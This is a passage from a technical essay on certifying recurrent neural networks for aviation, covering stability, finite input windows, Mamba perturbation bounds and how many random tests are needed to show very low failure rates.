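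They set both matrices to zero, so that the gates depend only on the layer's input, as in the minGRU models of the previous section. In one layer, the distance between two states with the same inputs then shrinks by at least the factor $\bar f$ at every step. Later layers receive inputs that converge, so they converge as well. De Carli and colleagues call this a decoupled-gate network and prove that it is incrementally stable for any weights. The guarantee doesn't limit how long convergence takes, and it can be arbitrarily slow if a forget gate is close to 1.

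### Tasks that need a long memory

A strong stability requirement conflicts with some tasks. Miller and Hardt, who define stability as contraction, state that "stable models cannot have long-term memory". Ceni and colleagues give the example of a running sum modulo $N$, in which the count starts again from 0 when it reaches $N$. For $N = 2$, the network has to output whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Changing the first input must change every later answer, so a network that forgets its first input cannot do the task.

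The word "stable" can even mean the opposite of forgetting. Omlin and Giles (1996) constructed recurrent networks that imitate finite automata, simple machines with a fixed number of states. They call the network's internal representation of these states stable because it does not drift, so the network classifies strings of any length correctly.

Training complicates the conflict. In 1994, Bengio, Simard and Frasconi described a trade-off between storing information for a long time and learning efficiently by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights according to how small changes in them affect the error. In the latch, for example, a small difference in the state near 0.957 shrinks to about a sixth at every step. After ten steps, a slightly larger first input would have changed the state by almost nothing, so gradient descent gets almost no signal about that input, even though the network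 still stores its sign.

Wang, Li and Li (2023), in *Inverse Approximation Theory for Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks*, prove a related limit. If recurrent networks approximate a target behavior ever more closely as they get wider, and the approximation tolerates small changes in the weights, then the target's memory must decay exponentially. They measure memory by how fast the output is still changing some time after the input has switched from zero to a constant value. A latch that has settled would count as having almost no memory by this measure, so the theorem is about slow fading rather than permanent storage. Wang and colleagues also find that parameterizing the weights differently eases the problem.

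According to *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks* (2026), recurrent networks learn long-time dependencies better if training pushes their Lyapunov exponents towards zero. These exponents measure the average rate at which nearby states separate or converge. At zero, the states do neither and the network is at the edge of forgetting, so this training reduces the margin that a stability certificate needs.

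#### Imposing stability during training

The usual reply is that an engineer can impose stability during training for the many tasks that don't need a long memory. The conditions above are formulas in the weights, so they can serve as constraints or penalties. Bonassi and colleagues enforced their two inequalities while training a five-cell LSTM to model the acidity in a chemical reactor. Apart from an initial transient, the model reached a fit of 98% despite the limit of 2/3 on its forget gate.

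De Carli and colleagues compared three models of a similar reactor, using a slightly different measure of fit. An LSTM from earlier work, trained with a penalty for incremental instability, reached 96.5%. A chaos-free network without a penalty reached 96.1%, and a decoupled-gate network 95.6%. On a system of four water tanks, the chaos-free network reached 94.0% and the decoupled-gate network 92.6%. Yoshihara and colleagues found a similar trade-off with two tanks. A stronger penalty shortened the recovery time but made the predictions less accurate. They expect the loss of accuracy to become a significant problem for tasks that depend more on long-term memory.

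Miller and Hardt tested the reply on sequence tasks other than control. They first trained simple recurrent networks and LSTMs without constraints, and every one was unstable by their definition. They then retrained the best ones with a stability constraint, without retuning the other settings.

| Task and measure | Simple network, unconstrained | Simple network, stable | LSTM, unconstrained | LSTM, stable |
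|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music, error | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Travel queries, F1 score (higher is better) | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Next word, perplexity | 146.7 | 143.5 | 95.7 | 113.2 |
| Next character, bits | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

Requiring stability barely reduced the performance of simple networks, but it clearly reduced that of LSTMs in language modeling. Part of that loss may come from Miller and Hardt's conditions for LSTMs, which are restrictive and exclude many networks that do forget.

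#### Whether trained networks forget anyway

Miller and Hardt argue that requiring stability hurts performance less than these figures suggest, because the unconstrained LSTMs were already forgetting on real data. They fed the networks sequences from the dataset and used an optimizer to search for the pair of hidden states that converged least. Even these pairs moved closer together over about 80 steps for the character model and 100 for the word model. From such results they conjecture that feedforward networks can always approximate the recurrent networks people train in practice.

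This is reasonable evidence about typical behavior, but it isn't a certificate. The search may have missed the worst pair, and the result applies only to inputs like those in the data, whereas a latch can forget under some inputs and remember under others. Miller and Hardt also found that gradients vanished in the unconstrained models, so small changes to distant inputs hardly affected the error. On its own, that is weaker evidence of forgetting, since the latch's gradients vanish too.

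If a task requires permanent memory, the engineer can't use the third premise, but a deterministic check may still be possible because an invariant doesn't require the network to forget. In the latch, if no input exceeds 0.53 in magnitude, the states from 0.71 to 1 form an invariant, and so do those from −1 to −0.71. Once the state is in either interval, its sign stays the same for histories of any length.

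## Replacing an infinite history with a finite window

Zakrzewski's third premise is that a stable network needs only a finite number of recent inputs. He gives no formula for that number, but the calculation is short for a contracting network.

### How long the window has to be

Suppose that the contraction factor is $c$ per step and that no two states are ever more than $D$ apart. Take two histories that differ in the distant past but agree on their last $k$ inputs. When the shared inputs begin, the two states are at most $D$ apart. After one shared input they are at most $Dc$ apart, after two at most $Dc^2$, and after all of them at most $Dc^k$. To bring this below a tolerance $\tau$, we need

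$$k \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(D/\tau)}{\ln(1/c)},$$

rounded up to a whole number.

In the running example, $c$ is 0.9, and $D$ is 2 because tanh keeps every state between −1 and 1. For a tolerance of 0.001, the formula gives 7.601/0.1054 = 72.1, so the window is 73 inputs. In the exact worst case, the gap falls below 0.001 slightly sooner, after 66 steps. This case occurs when the two states start as far apart as possible, at about ±0.853, and every shared input is zero, which makes them converge most slowly.

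The window depends far more on $c$ than on the other two numbers. The table keeps $D = 2$ and $\tau = 0.001$ and assumes ten readings a second and 21 grid values per input.

| Contraction factor | Window (inputs) | Duration | Grid points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 | 1.1 seconds | 3.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| 0.9 | 73 | 7.3 seconds | 3 × 10⁹⁶ |
| 0.99 | 757 | 76 seconds | about 10¹⁰⁰¹ |
| 0.999 | 7,598 | about 13 minutes | about 10¹⁰⁰⁴⁶ |

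When $c$ is close to 1, halving its distance from 1 doubles the window. The tolerance matters less because it appears inside a logarithm. In the running example, making it ten times tighter adds only 21 inputs. An output layer that magnifies the hidden state has the same effect as a tighter tolerance. If it magnified the state 100 times, the window would grow from 73 inputs to 116.

### Adding the truncation error to the safety margin

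A check on the window runs the network from the starting state over every sequence of $k$ inputs. The output after a full history may differ from the window's output by up to $\tau$, so to prove that the output never exceeds a limit $b$, the check has to show that it never exceeds $b - \tau$ on the window.

With 73 inputs, the highest output in the running example is about 0.853. Adding the truncation error, which is at most 0.001, gives less than 0.855, so the output never exceeds 0.86, however long the history. With three inputs, the highest output is 0.818, but the truncation error could be as large as $2 \cdot 0.9^3 = 1.46$, so this result doesn't prove that longer histories stay within a limit of 0.83. The output exceeds that limit at the fourth step, where it reaches 0.844.

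A failure found over the window needs no such allowance. The running example starts at 0, so every run over the window is a history that could occur, and any violation in it is real. The window also covers shorter histories, because zero inputs leave the state at 0, so an engineer can pad a short history with them. A network with constant terms may drift away from its starting state under zero inputs, so its short histories need a separate check.

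### What the window does for a grid

Truncation turns the recurrent network into a time-delay network, which in the running example has one signal and 72 delays. Zakrzewski had already written that a grid is practical only for very few delays on a few signals, and the fourth premise follows from this. With 20 intervals for each of the 73 inputs, a grid has $21^{73}$ points, about $3 \times 10^{96}$. At his 20 million evaluations a second, checking them would take about $5 \times 10^{81}$ years.

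Even then, the guarantee would be loose. Any input sequence stays within 0.05 of some grid sequence at every step. By the robustness bound that follows from contraction, their outputs can still differ by as much as

$$\frac{0.5 \cdot 0.05}{1 - 0.9} = 0.25.$$

This is 250 times the truncation error. Reducing it to 0.001 would take 5,001 values per input and about $10^{270}$ points.

Because the network's memory fades, the grid needs fewer values for older inputs. An input from 40 steps ago can move the output by at most 1.5% as much as the current one, and the oldest inputs need only one value each. But even if we choose the number of values for each input to minimize the total number of runs, the same guarantee of 0.25 still takes at least $10^{46}$ runs.

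A grid check is still practical for a network that forgets quickly enough. With $c = 0.5$ and a tolerance of 0.01, the window is eight inputs, and checking a grid with 21 values per input takes half an hour. Zakrzewski was therefore right to hedge the fourth premise. Fast sampling makes such networks rarer, though. If the effect of a disturbance lasts one second, reading the sensors ten times as often makes the window ten times as long.

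Window size is much less of an obstacle for methods that use the weights. In the running example, 73 steps of interval arithmetic take almost no time. These methods can also avoid the truncation error by starting from every possible state instead of from 0. In the running example, two steps starting from the whole interval between −1 and 1 were enough to prove that the output never exceeds 0.87. The window can be this short because the proof only has to show that the output stays below the limit despite the remaining uncertainty about the past, rather than determine the output to within 0.001.

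### Theorems on finite windows

The calculation above is a version of a result by Miller and Hardt. They define a truncated model, which restarts from a hidden state of zero $k$ steps before each output, and prove that its state stays within $\tau$ of the full model's if

$$k \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\ln(1/c)}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{L\,B}{(1-c)\,\tau}\right),$$

where $B$ is the size of the largest input and $L$ limits how strongly an input can move the state. In place of $D$, this formula has $LB/(1-c)$, a limit on the size of the state that follows from contraction. For the running example it is 5, although tanh keeps the state below 1, so the formula gives 81 inputs instead of 73.

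Hanson and Raginsky (2019), in *Universal Approximation of Input-Output Maps by Temporal Convolutional Nets*, start from the outputs instead of the hidden states. They use approximately finite memory, a property that Sandberg introduced in 1991. A system has this property if, for every tolerance, there is a number $m$ such that replacing all inputs more than $m$ steps old with zeros changes the output by no more than the tolerance, at any time and for any admissible input. The definition involves only inputs and outputs, so hidden variables that never affect the output cannot prevent a system from having the property. For systems whose output varies continuously with their inputs, approximately finite memory is equivalent to fading memory.

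Their main theorem covers every system with these properties whose rule doesn't change over time. For any tolerance, a temporal convolutional network can match the system's output to within that tolerance at every step, however long the sequence. This feedforward network computes each output from a fixed number of recent inputs. The proof uses part of the tolerance for the error from dropping old inputs and the rest for the error from approximating the dependence on the remaining inputs with ReLU units.

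The second part is expensive. The network in the proof has only $m+2$ units per layer, but its depth can be as large as

$$\left(\frac{C\,R}{\delta}\right)^{m+2},$$

where $R$ is the largest input, $C$ is an unspecified constant, and $\delta$ is how far the inputs can move before the output changes by more than the second part of the tolerance. In the running example, if the tolerance of 0.001 is split equally, $\delta$ is 0.0001 and the exponent is about 80. Even with $C = 1$, the depth would be a number of more than 300 digits. The exponent appears for the same reason as in Nesterov's result on grids, because the construction uses only how fast the output can change. Someone who has the weights can simply unroll the running example into 73 layers with one unit each.

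For recurrent networks, Hanson and Raginsky derive the window from incremental stability, a weaker condition than contraction. Their formula adds up the remaining influence of all older steps, which must shrink fast enough for the sum to be finite. It does for contracting networks, and the formula gives a window of 110 inputs for the running example. The formula also covers networks that contract only under a weighted distance.

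The sum is infinite for the tanh unit with a recurrent weight of 1, which forgets without contracting. A finite window still exists, because the direct argument at the start of this section requires only that the gap itself fall below the tolerance. But the gap shrinks so slowly that a tolerance of 0.001 requires a window of about six million inputs, and a tolerance ten times tighter requires one a hundred times as long. A proof that a finite window exists can therefore be of little practical use if it doesn't give a rate of forgetting.

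Miller and Hardt also tried truncation on networks that did not meet their stability condition. In language and music modeling, a longer window improved performance at first and then made little difference. For simple recurrent networks, very long windows made performance slightly worse, possibly because training became unstable. These results are average scores on test data, so they suggest that a finite window is enough for typical sequences but don't bound the worst-case error.

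### Building the window into the network

If a task needs only recent inputs, an engineer can use a windowed network from the start. The network's memory is exactly finite, so it needs no proof of stability and has no truncation error. It can also process different parts of a sequence in parallel. Hanson adds that unlimited memory has brought little benefit in practice and that recurrent networks often fail tests designed to measure such memory. However, a recurrent network reuses one set of weights at every step. Miller and Hardt point out that implementing its truncated version as an ordinary feedforward network multiplies the number of weights by the length of the window.

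Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, uses a windowed design to estimate how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, describe the estimator as a convolutional network that reads condition indicators, which are measurements related to the bearing's wear, over a window of time. Collins and EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, applied formal methods to this estimator in a study summarized in EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*. The estimator's output supports maintenance on the ground and does not control anything in flight.

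In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) turned the requirements into mathematical properties, including stability and monotonicity. Stability here has a meaning specific to the application, different from its meaning in control theory. Monotonicity concerns how the estimate responds to the sequence of values that an indicator takes within the window. Existing verifiers could not handle these global properties efficiently, so the team replaced each one with a set of local properties around the points of a test dataset. They checked these in two steps, using abstract interpretation (a general framework that includes bound propagation) and a search for counterexamples by simulation.

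By using a finite window, the team avoided having to reason about unlimited histories, but they did not obtain a global guarantee. Kirov and colleagues left for future work any bound on how much is missed by checking local properties instead. EASA likewise concludes that formal methods still need to scale better before they can handle models with many inputs. This study ran into a limit with tools that use the weights, similar to the one in Zakrzewski's fourth premise about grids.

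### When no useful window exists

A latch has no window at all, since its first input can matter forever. In a state-space model such as Mamba, a window may exist and still be far too long to use. As described earlier, each number in Mamba's state keeps a share $a_t$ of its old value and takes the remaining share, $1-a_t$, from a target value $v_t$. (The released code treats the input term slightly differently.) The share that it keeps is

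$$a_t = e^{-\lambda\Delta_t},$$

where $\lambda$ is a fixed positive number. The model computes both the target value and the time step $\Delta_t$ from its inputs, and the smaller the time step, the closer $a_t$ is to 1. Mamba computes $\Delta_t$ with a function called softplus, whose values are always positive but can be arbitrarily close to zero. The guaranteed rate of forgetting therefore depends on the smallest time step that any input could produce.

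In *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, Humphries and Midgley (2026) trained a small two-block Mamba model to predict price movements from one day of updates to the list of buy and sell orders for SPY, a fund that tracks the American stock market. Using interval arithmetic on the weights, they calculated a lower bound on the time step of about $10^{-21}$ in the first block and $10^{-17}$ in the second.

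With $\lambda\Delta_t$ as small as $10^{-21}$, the contraction factor is about $1 - 10^{-21}$. If $D$ is again 2,000 times the tolerance, the window is about $7.6 \times 10^{21}$ inputs. The day of data contained 4.55 million records, so the window would span more than $10^{15}$ such trading days. The time steps on real data may be far larger than the lower bound, but a guarantee for every input must cover the smallest possible step. Rounding makes the problem worse, because $1 - 10^{-21}$ rounds to exactly 1 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so the influence of earlier inputs would not decay at all.

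The designer can prevent this by restricting the time step. Humphries and Midgley trained a second model whose time step always stays between 0.001 and 0.1. For its slowest state, the same calculation gives a window of roughly 8,000 inputs. That is far too many for a grid, but the network could process them quickly in a simulation. The restriction also limits how long the model can retain information.

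#### A bound that needs no window

Although the first model has no useful window, Humphries and Midgley limit how much small changes to its inputs can move its state. They compare two runs from the same starting state. At every step, the two target values differ by at most $\eta$, and the two time steps differ by at most a factor of $e^{\rho}$. If the starting state and the second run's targets are never larger than $M$ in size, then the states never differ by more than

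$$E = \eta + 2M(e^{\rho} - 1),$$

however long the sequence is. With $M = 1$, identical targets and time steps that differ by about 1% ($\rho = 0.01$), the limit is 0.0201.

The proof works because a state that forgets slowly also takes in new errors slowly. Changing the time step by a factor of at most $e^{\rho}$ changes $a_t$ by at most $(e^{\rho}-1)(1-a_t)$, which shrinks to zero as $a_t$ approaches 1. The gap between the two runs then satisfies

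$$|h_t - h'_t| \;\le\; a_t\,|h_{t-1} - h'_{t-1}| + (1-a_t)\,E.$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the previous gap and $E$, so a gap that starts at zero can't exceed $E$, however small the time step is. Humphries and Midgley also construct pairs of runs whose gap comes close to half this limit when $\rho$ is small and the targets are identical, so no bound based on the same three numbers could be much more than twice as tight.

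An earlier bound by Cao and colleagues measures the change in the time step as a difference instead of a ratio. It grows in proportion to the length of the sequence unless the time step has a positive lower bound. For the model with the softplus time step, a certificate built on that approach was about 20,000 times looser than the new certificate at 5,000 steps. The time step's lower bound of $10^{-21}$ eventually stops the growth, but only when the certificate built on the earlier approach is more than $10^{19}$ times as large as the new one.

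The new bound limits the effect of small input changes over a history of any length, but it doesn't show that the model forgets old inputs, so an engineer can't use it to shorten the history. If the two runs start from different states, the bound guarantees only that the gap between them never exceeds the larger of $E$ and the initial gap. Different distant pasts can leave the model in different states, and the bound doesn't guarantee that this difference becomes negligible after any number of steps.

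The bound is also very loose for a whole block, which contains many such states and several other layers. For the first block of the model with the softplus time step, the certificate allows the output to change by about 18 million times the change in the block's normalized input. Humphries and Midgley used gradient attacks to search for the most damaging small changes, over sequences of up to 5,000 steps. Across both models, the certificates were between 306,000 and 3.2 million times the largest effect the attacks found. The true worst case lies somewhere in between, since an attack can miss it.

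The bound is loose mostly because it must hold for every possible input. When Humphries and Midgley instead followed small changes around a recorded sequence, their bound was at most 12.7 times the effect that the attacks found. However, that bound holds only near that sequence and would have to be recomputed for every new one.

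## How many random tests are needed

A grid for the running example's 73-input window would need about $3 \times 10^{96}$ points. Zakrzewski's fifth premise, that random testing needs no more tests for such a window than for a fuel gauge with five inputs, is correct and has a short proof. But random tests can only show that failures are rare, and it is hard to show that they are rare enough to meet aviation's reliability targets.

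### The zero-failure rule

Let $p$ be the failure probability under a stated distribution of input histories, and let the failure set be all the histories that violate the property. (Choosing the distribution is a separate problem, and a hard one for recurrent networks.) One test misses the failure set with probability $1-p$, so $M$ independent tests all miss it with probability $(1-p)^M$. If $p$ is at least ε, this is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^M$. To keep it below δ, we need

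$$M \;\ge\; \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)} \;\approx\; \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

In the running example, the property "the output never exceeds 0.83" fails at the fourth step. If the four inputs are drawn independently and uniformly from between −1 and 1, about one history in 27,000 breaks the limit. An engineer who chose ε = δ = 0.001 would run 6,905 tests, and the network would pass all of them more than three times out of four. Passing would correctly indicate that $p$ is below 0.001, even though the property is false.

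The formula contains ε and δ but not the number of inputs, because each test lands in the failure set with probability $p$ whether the set lies in two dimensions or 200.

Dimension can still matter because it can affect $p$. If a fault appears only when each of the last $k$ inputs is in the top tenth of its range, then $p$ is $10^{-k}$ for independent uniform inputs, and finding the fault takes about $10^k$ tests. The number of tests needed to show that $p$ is below ε stays the same, but a fault that depends on many inputs is more likely to have a probability below ε. For example, the property "the output never exceeds 0.85" fails at the fifth step, but only for about one random five-step history in two billion. A check with ε = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 10⁻⁹ takes 21 million tests and would miss this failure about 99% of the time, while five steps of interval arithmetic find it.

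The rule also needs independent tests. Computers produce pseudorandom numbers from a fixed formula, and Zakrzewski points out that the sequence must be long enough to supply every input of every test. A generator with a 32-bit internal state repeats after at most 4.3 billion numbers, and repeated tests add no information.

### Why the general bound needs so many more tests

Zakrzewski first tried a standard formula for random sampling, the Chernoff bound. It limits the chance that the observed share of failures is lower than the true failure probability by more than ε, and it requires

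$$M \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

The table compares the two rules for δ = 10⁻⁹, assuming each test takes one microsecond on a single processor. The Chernoff figures are rounded to powers of ten.

| ε | Zero-failure tests | Time | Chernoff tests | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 2.07 × 10⁷ | 21 seconds | 10¹³ | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | 2.07 × 10⁸ | 3.5 minutes | 10¹⁵ | 32 years |
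| 10⁻⁸ | 2.07 × 10⁹ | 35 minutes | 10¹⁷ | 3,200 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 2.07 × 10¹⁰ | under 6 hours | 10¹⁹ | 317,000 years |

The gap is so large because the Chernoff bound holds for any number of observed failures, so it has to cover a network that fails about half the time, where the observed share of failures fluctuates most. Measuring a share near one half to within ε takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ tests, but this precision is unnecessary because a network that fails so often will be rejected anyway. The zero-failure rule covers only the case where no test fails. If $p$ is at least ε, there should be, on average, at least one failure per $1/\varepsilon$ tests, so a run many times longer than $1/\varepsilon$ without a failure is strong evidence that $p$ is below ε.

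With either rule, reducing δ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰ only doubles the number of tests. Reducing ε by the same factor takes far more. If ten million random tests, about as many as a large fuel-gauge grid has points, all passed, they would show at δ = 10⁻⁹ that $p$ is below about two in a million. With the Chernoff bound, the same number of tests gives an ε no smaller than about one in a thousand.

### When a test fails

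Under Zakrzewski's rule, a network that fails a single test has not passed. He suggests that the engineer may then widen the limits to include the largest error seen. For a single upper limit, this requires no new tests. Let $b$ be the value that the output exceeds with probability ε. The largest of $M$ outputs is below $b$ only if all of them are, which happens with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^M$. The largest output seen can therefore serve as the new limit, with the same ε and δ.

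If the limit can't change, the engineer must change the network and restart the test count from zero. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that earlier tests don't carry over because a repair can introduce a new fault. The only way to gain confidence in the repair seems to be to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. Some statistical models account for the improvement from each repair, but with diminishing returns. After 40 failures in one command-and-control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times.

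Repeated attempts also weaken the guarantee. Zakrzewski's procedure retrains and retests a rejected network until a version passes. If every candidate is bad, the chance that at least one of $k$ candidates passes can be close to $k\delta$ when $k\delta$ is small. This is harmless when $\delta$ is $10^{-9}$, but when $\delta$ is 1%, a hundred bad candidates can have a 63% chance of producing at least one pass.

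For ε = δ = 10⁻⁹, a rule that accepts at most one failure needs 2.39 × 10¹⁰ tests, about 16% more than the zero-failure rule. If one test fails, an engineer who chose this rule before testing began still doesn't need the 10¹⁹ tests that the Chernoff bound requires.

### What a pass means

The chance that a passing network is bad, meaning it fails more often than ε, can be much larger than δ, because it also depends on what share of the tested networks are bad. Suppose δ is 1% and a poor training process produces 990 bad networks for every ten perfect ones. About ten of the bad networks could pass, along with the ten perfect ones, so half of the networks that pass would be bad.

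The test can also reject a network that meets the requirement. With ε = δ = 10⁻⁹, a network whose failure probability is a tenth of ε passes only about one time in eight. To pass 99% of the time, a network must have a failure probability about 2,000 times smaller than ε.

### The Bayesian version and the dispute over priors

To calculate the probability that a particular network fails too often, we need a prior, which is a probability distribution that describes what we believe about $p$ before the test. Zakrzewski starts with a uniform prior, under which every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The probability of no failures in $M$ tests is then

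$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^M\,dp = \frac{1}{M+1}.$$

By Bayes' rule, the density of $p$ after $M$ tests without a failure is $(M+1)(1-p)^M$. Two results follow:

$$\Pr(p > \varepsilon) = (1-\varepsilon)^{M+1}, \qquad \text{average value of } p = \frac{1}{M+2}.$$

The first gives the zero-failure rule again, with one fewer test, and δ is now the probability that $p$ exceeds ε. The second is the probability that the next run fails. After 2.07 × 10¹⁰ tests without a failure, it is about 5 × 10⁻¹¹, or a twentieth of ε. If this probability only has to be below 10⁻⁹, a billion such tests are enough.

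These results depend on the prior, and Zakrzewski acknowledges that an analyst could skew them by choosing a convenient one. He considers the uniform prior cautious because it treats a network that fails 95% of the time as just as likely as one that fails 5% of the time. He also shows that priors that are uniform between 0 and a limit below 1 all require fewer tests.

That comparison, however, covers only one family of priors. Someone who believed before the test that $p$ lay between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁹ would still have to estimate it at 10⁻¹⁰ or more afterwards, at least twice the figure from the uniform prior. The uniform prior is pessimistic mainly because it gives weight to large failure probabilities, which even a short test rules out. The final estimate depends on prior beliefs about very small failure probabilities, about which the test provides little information.

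Zakrzewski defends the use of a prior by arguing that it is a model like any other in engineering, and that it would be absurd to ignore what one knows about a network. Training also starts from random weights and often uses random data, so the trained network is in effect a random draw from a family of possible networks. That suggests basing the prior on how earlier networks from the same process turned out. But Littlewood and Strigini show that such a record supports only weak beliefs. If a development method has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$, and we start with a uniform prior on its success rate, the chance that it succeeds next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$, so after ten successes there is still a one-in-twelve chance that the next product misses its target.

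In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues expect expert judgment to remain important because much of the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. According to Littlewood and Strigini, Bayesian and classical methods generally agree to within a factor of ten unless the prior is extremely strong.

### From flight hours to single runs

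Zakrzewski's under-six-hours figure is for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per run of the network, but aviation requirements usually give a limit per flight hour. A network that runs ten times a second runs 36,000 times an hour, so a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour becomes

$$\frac{10^{-9}}{36{,}000} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{-14}$$

per run. (The patent application prints 2.78 × 10⁻¹³, an arithmetical slip.) With δ = 10⁻⁹, the zero-failure rule then requires about 7.5 × 10¹⁴ tests, which would take 24 years at a microsecond each. The 64,000-processor computer that Zakrzewski mentions could do it in just over three hours, but only if a test really takes a microsecond, which is unlikely when each test is a long simulated sequence.

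Zakrzewski suggests that the limit per run could be much less strict, because one bad output may have no effect on the aircraft. Other components filter the network's output, and a failure might have to last for several runs before it matters. If it takes three consecutive failures, and they are independent, the probability per run only has to satisfy

$$p^3 \le 2.8 \times 10^{-14}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \le 3.0 \times 10^{-5}.$$

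(Because of the slip, the patent application gives 6.52 × 10⁻⁵.) About 680,000 tests would then be enough, roughly a billion times fewer.

Almost all of that saving depends on failures being independent, which Zakrzewski himself warns is unrealistic. A tenth of a second after a failure, the aircraft has nearly the same position and fuel level, so the network's input is probably still in or near the failure set. If a failure has a 90% chance of continuing at the next run and $p = 3.0 \times 10^{-5}$, a series of three or more failures would occur about once every 11 flight hours instead of once in a billion.

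In a recurrent network, failures can cluster even when the inputs are independent, because the hidden state carries over from one step to the next. In the running example, the output exceeds 0.83 at the fourth step in about one random history in 27,000. When it does, it has about a 6% chance of exceeding 0.83 at the fifth step too.

Engineers face the same problem when they combine several programs and let them vote. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if they had failed independently. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are difficult for every version.

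### The limits of testing for very high reliability

A limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour is not excessive for a single system. By Littlewood and Strigini's figures, it corresponds to about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They add that the official figure of 10⁻⁹ for civil transport aircraft excludes software faults, so applying it to a neural network extends it beyond its official scope.

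Both pairs of researchers concluded that testing cannot demonstrate such a rate. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, without a strong prior, a system that has run for some time without failure has only an even chance of running that long again before it fails. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free observation first, or about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli use a target ten times stricter, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

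These figures differ from Zakrzewski's because of the speed of testing; the statistics are essentially the same. Butler and Finelli's example runs in real time, at a tenth of a second per input, while Zakrzewski assumes a microsecond, which is 100,000 times faster. Butler and Finelli also considered faster testing, and agreed that it could work for a system that receives inputs rarely and runs quickly. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, testing to their target would take 16 days.

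They argued that this would not help with real-time control, because such systems tend to use all the available computing power and so cannot run much faster than real time, and because checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. The first reason is weak for a small feedforward network, which a modern processor can evaluate in far less than a tenth of a second. The second is stronger, because the correct answer may have to come from a simulation of the aircraft. Zakrzewski himself calls a microsecond "rather optimistic" for evaluating both the network and the reference function.

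For less demanding targets, the disagreement mostly disappears. Butler and Finelli classify failure rates between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷ per hour as moderate reliability. At 10⁻⁵ per hour and ten runs a second, the zero-failure rule requires about 7.5 × 10¹⁰ tests, which would take about 21 hours at a microsecond each. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though measuring it is unlikely to be practical in every such case. He warns that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk where such a measurement is possible.

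### Whether regulators accept statistical evidence

Zakrzewski expected resistance from certification authorities, because deterministic verification was a long-standing principle for software. Besides his argument that the model of the aircraft is itself uncertain, he offered two replies. The first was that aerospace engineers already use random simulation to check algorithms that are too complex to analyze, such as a table of optimal control actions. This shows that simulation can count as evidence, but not that anyone has accepted it as proof of a rate like 10⁻⁹ per hour.

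His other reply was that a neural network in a fuel gauge acts as a virtual sensor. Regulators accept statistical reliability figures for physical sensors, so they could treat an occasional wrong output as measurement noise. The comparison partly holds, because the inputs a network receives in flight vary randomly. But Butler and Finelli point out that software does not wear out or break, and its faults are present from the start. Every aircraft with the same network has the same failure set, so a second copy offers no protection against it.

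Some standards outside aviation already recommend statistical testing. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends it for validating software at its most demanding safety level, but notes that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

Aviation regulators now ask for statistical evidence about neural networks, but for less critical functions. According to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, September 2025), the FAA expects applicants to set requirements for a trained model's "expected error" and "level of confidence", and then show that the deployed system meets them. EASA asks for quantifiable generalization bounds, which limit how much worse a model may perform on new data than on the data used to develop it.

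At first, EASA will not accept machine learning in components at the two highest assurance levels, A and B. The first edition of the international standard ED-324/ARP6983 also covers only levels C and D. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target publication date.

The FAA has approved a method for showing that one neural network, from Collins Aerospace, complies with the agency's rules. The network recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, who makes the decision. Collins chose a level D function, and its evidence included test results on accuracy and reliability.

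European rules are still developing. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and extended its draft guidance to advanced automation in June 2026. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) asked for evidence in proportion to the safety risk, covering normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, but did not specify sample sizes or failure rates.

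The number of inputs matters again under one European requirement. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that EASA's guidelines require applicants to demonstrate complete coverage of the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system may operate. Random tests can show that failures are rare without covering much of that domain. In the running example, dividing each of the 73 inputs in the window into just a lower and an upper half gives about 10²² combinations. Twenty billion random tests would reach at most about two in every trillion of them.

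## When each test is a long simulated sequence

Random testing avoids the exponential growth of a grid, but for a recurrent network each test is a whole sequence. Zakrzewski's sixth premise is that this may make the total computation too large. The total is the number of tests multiplied by the number of steps in each. For a contracting network, the zero-failure rule gives the first number and the window gives the second:

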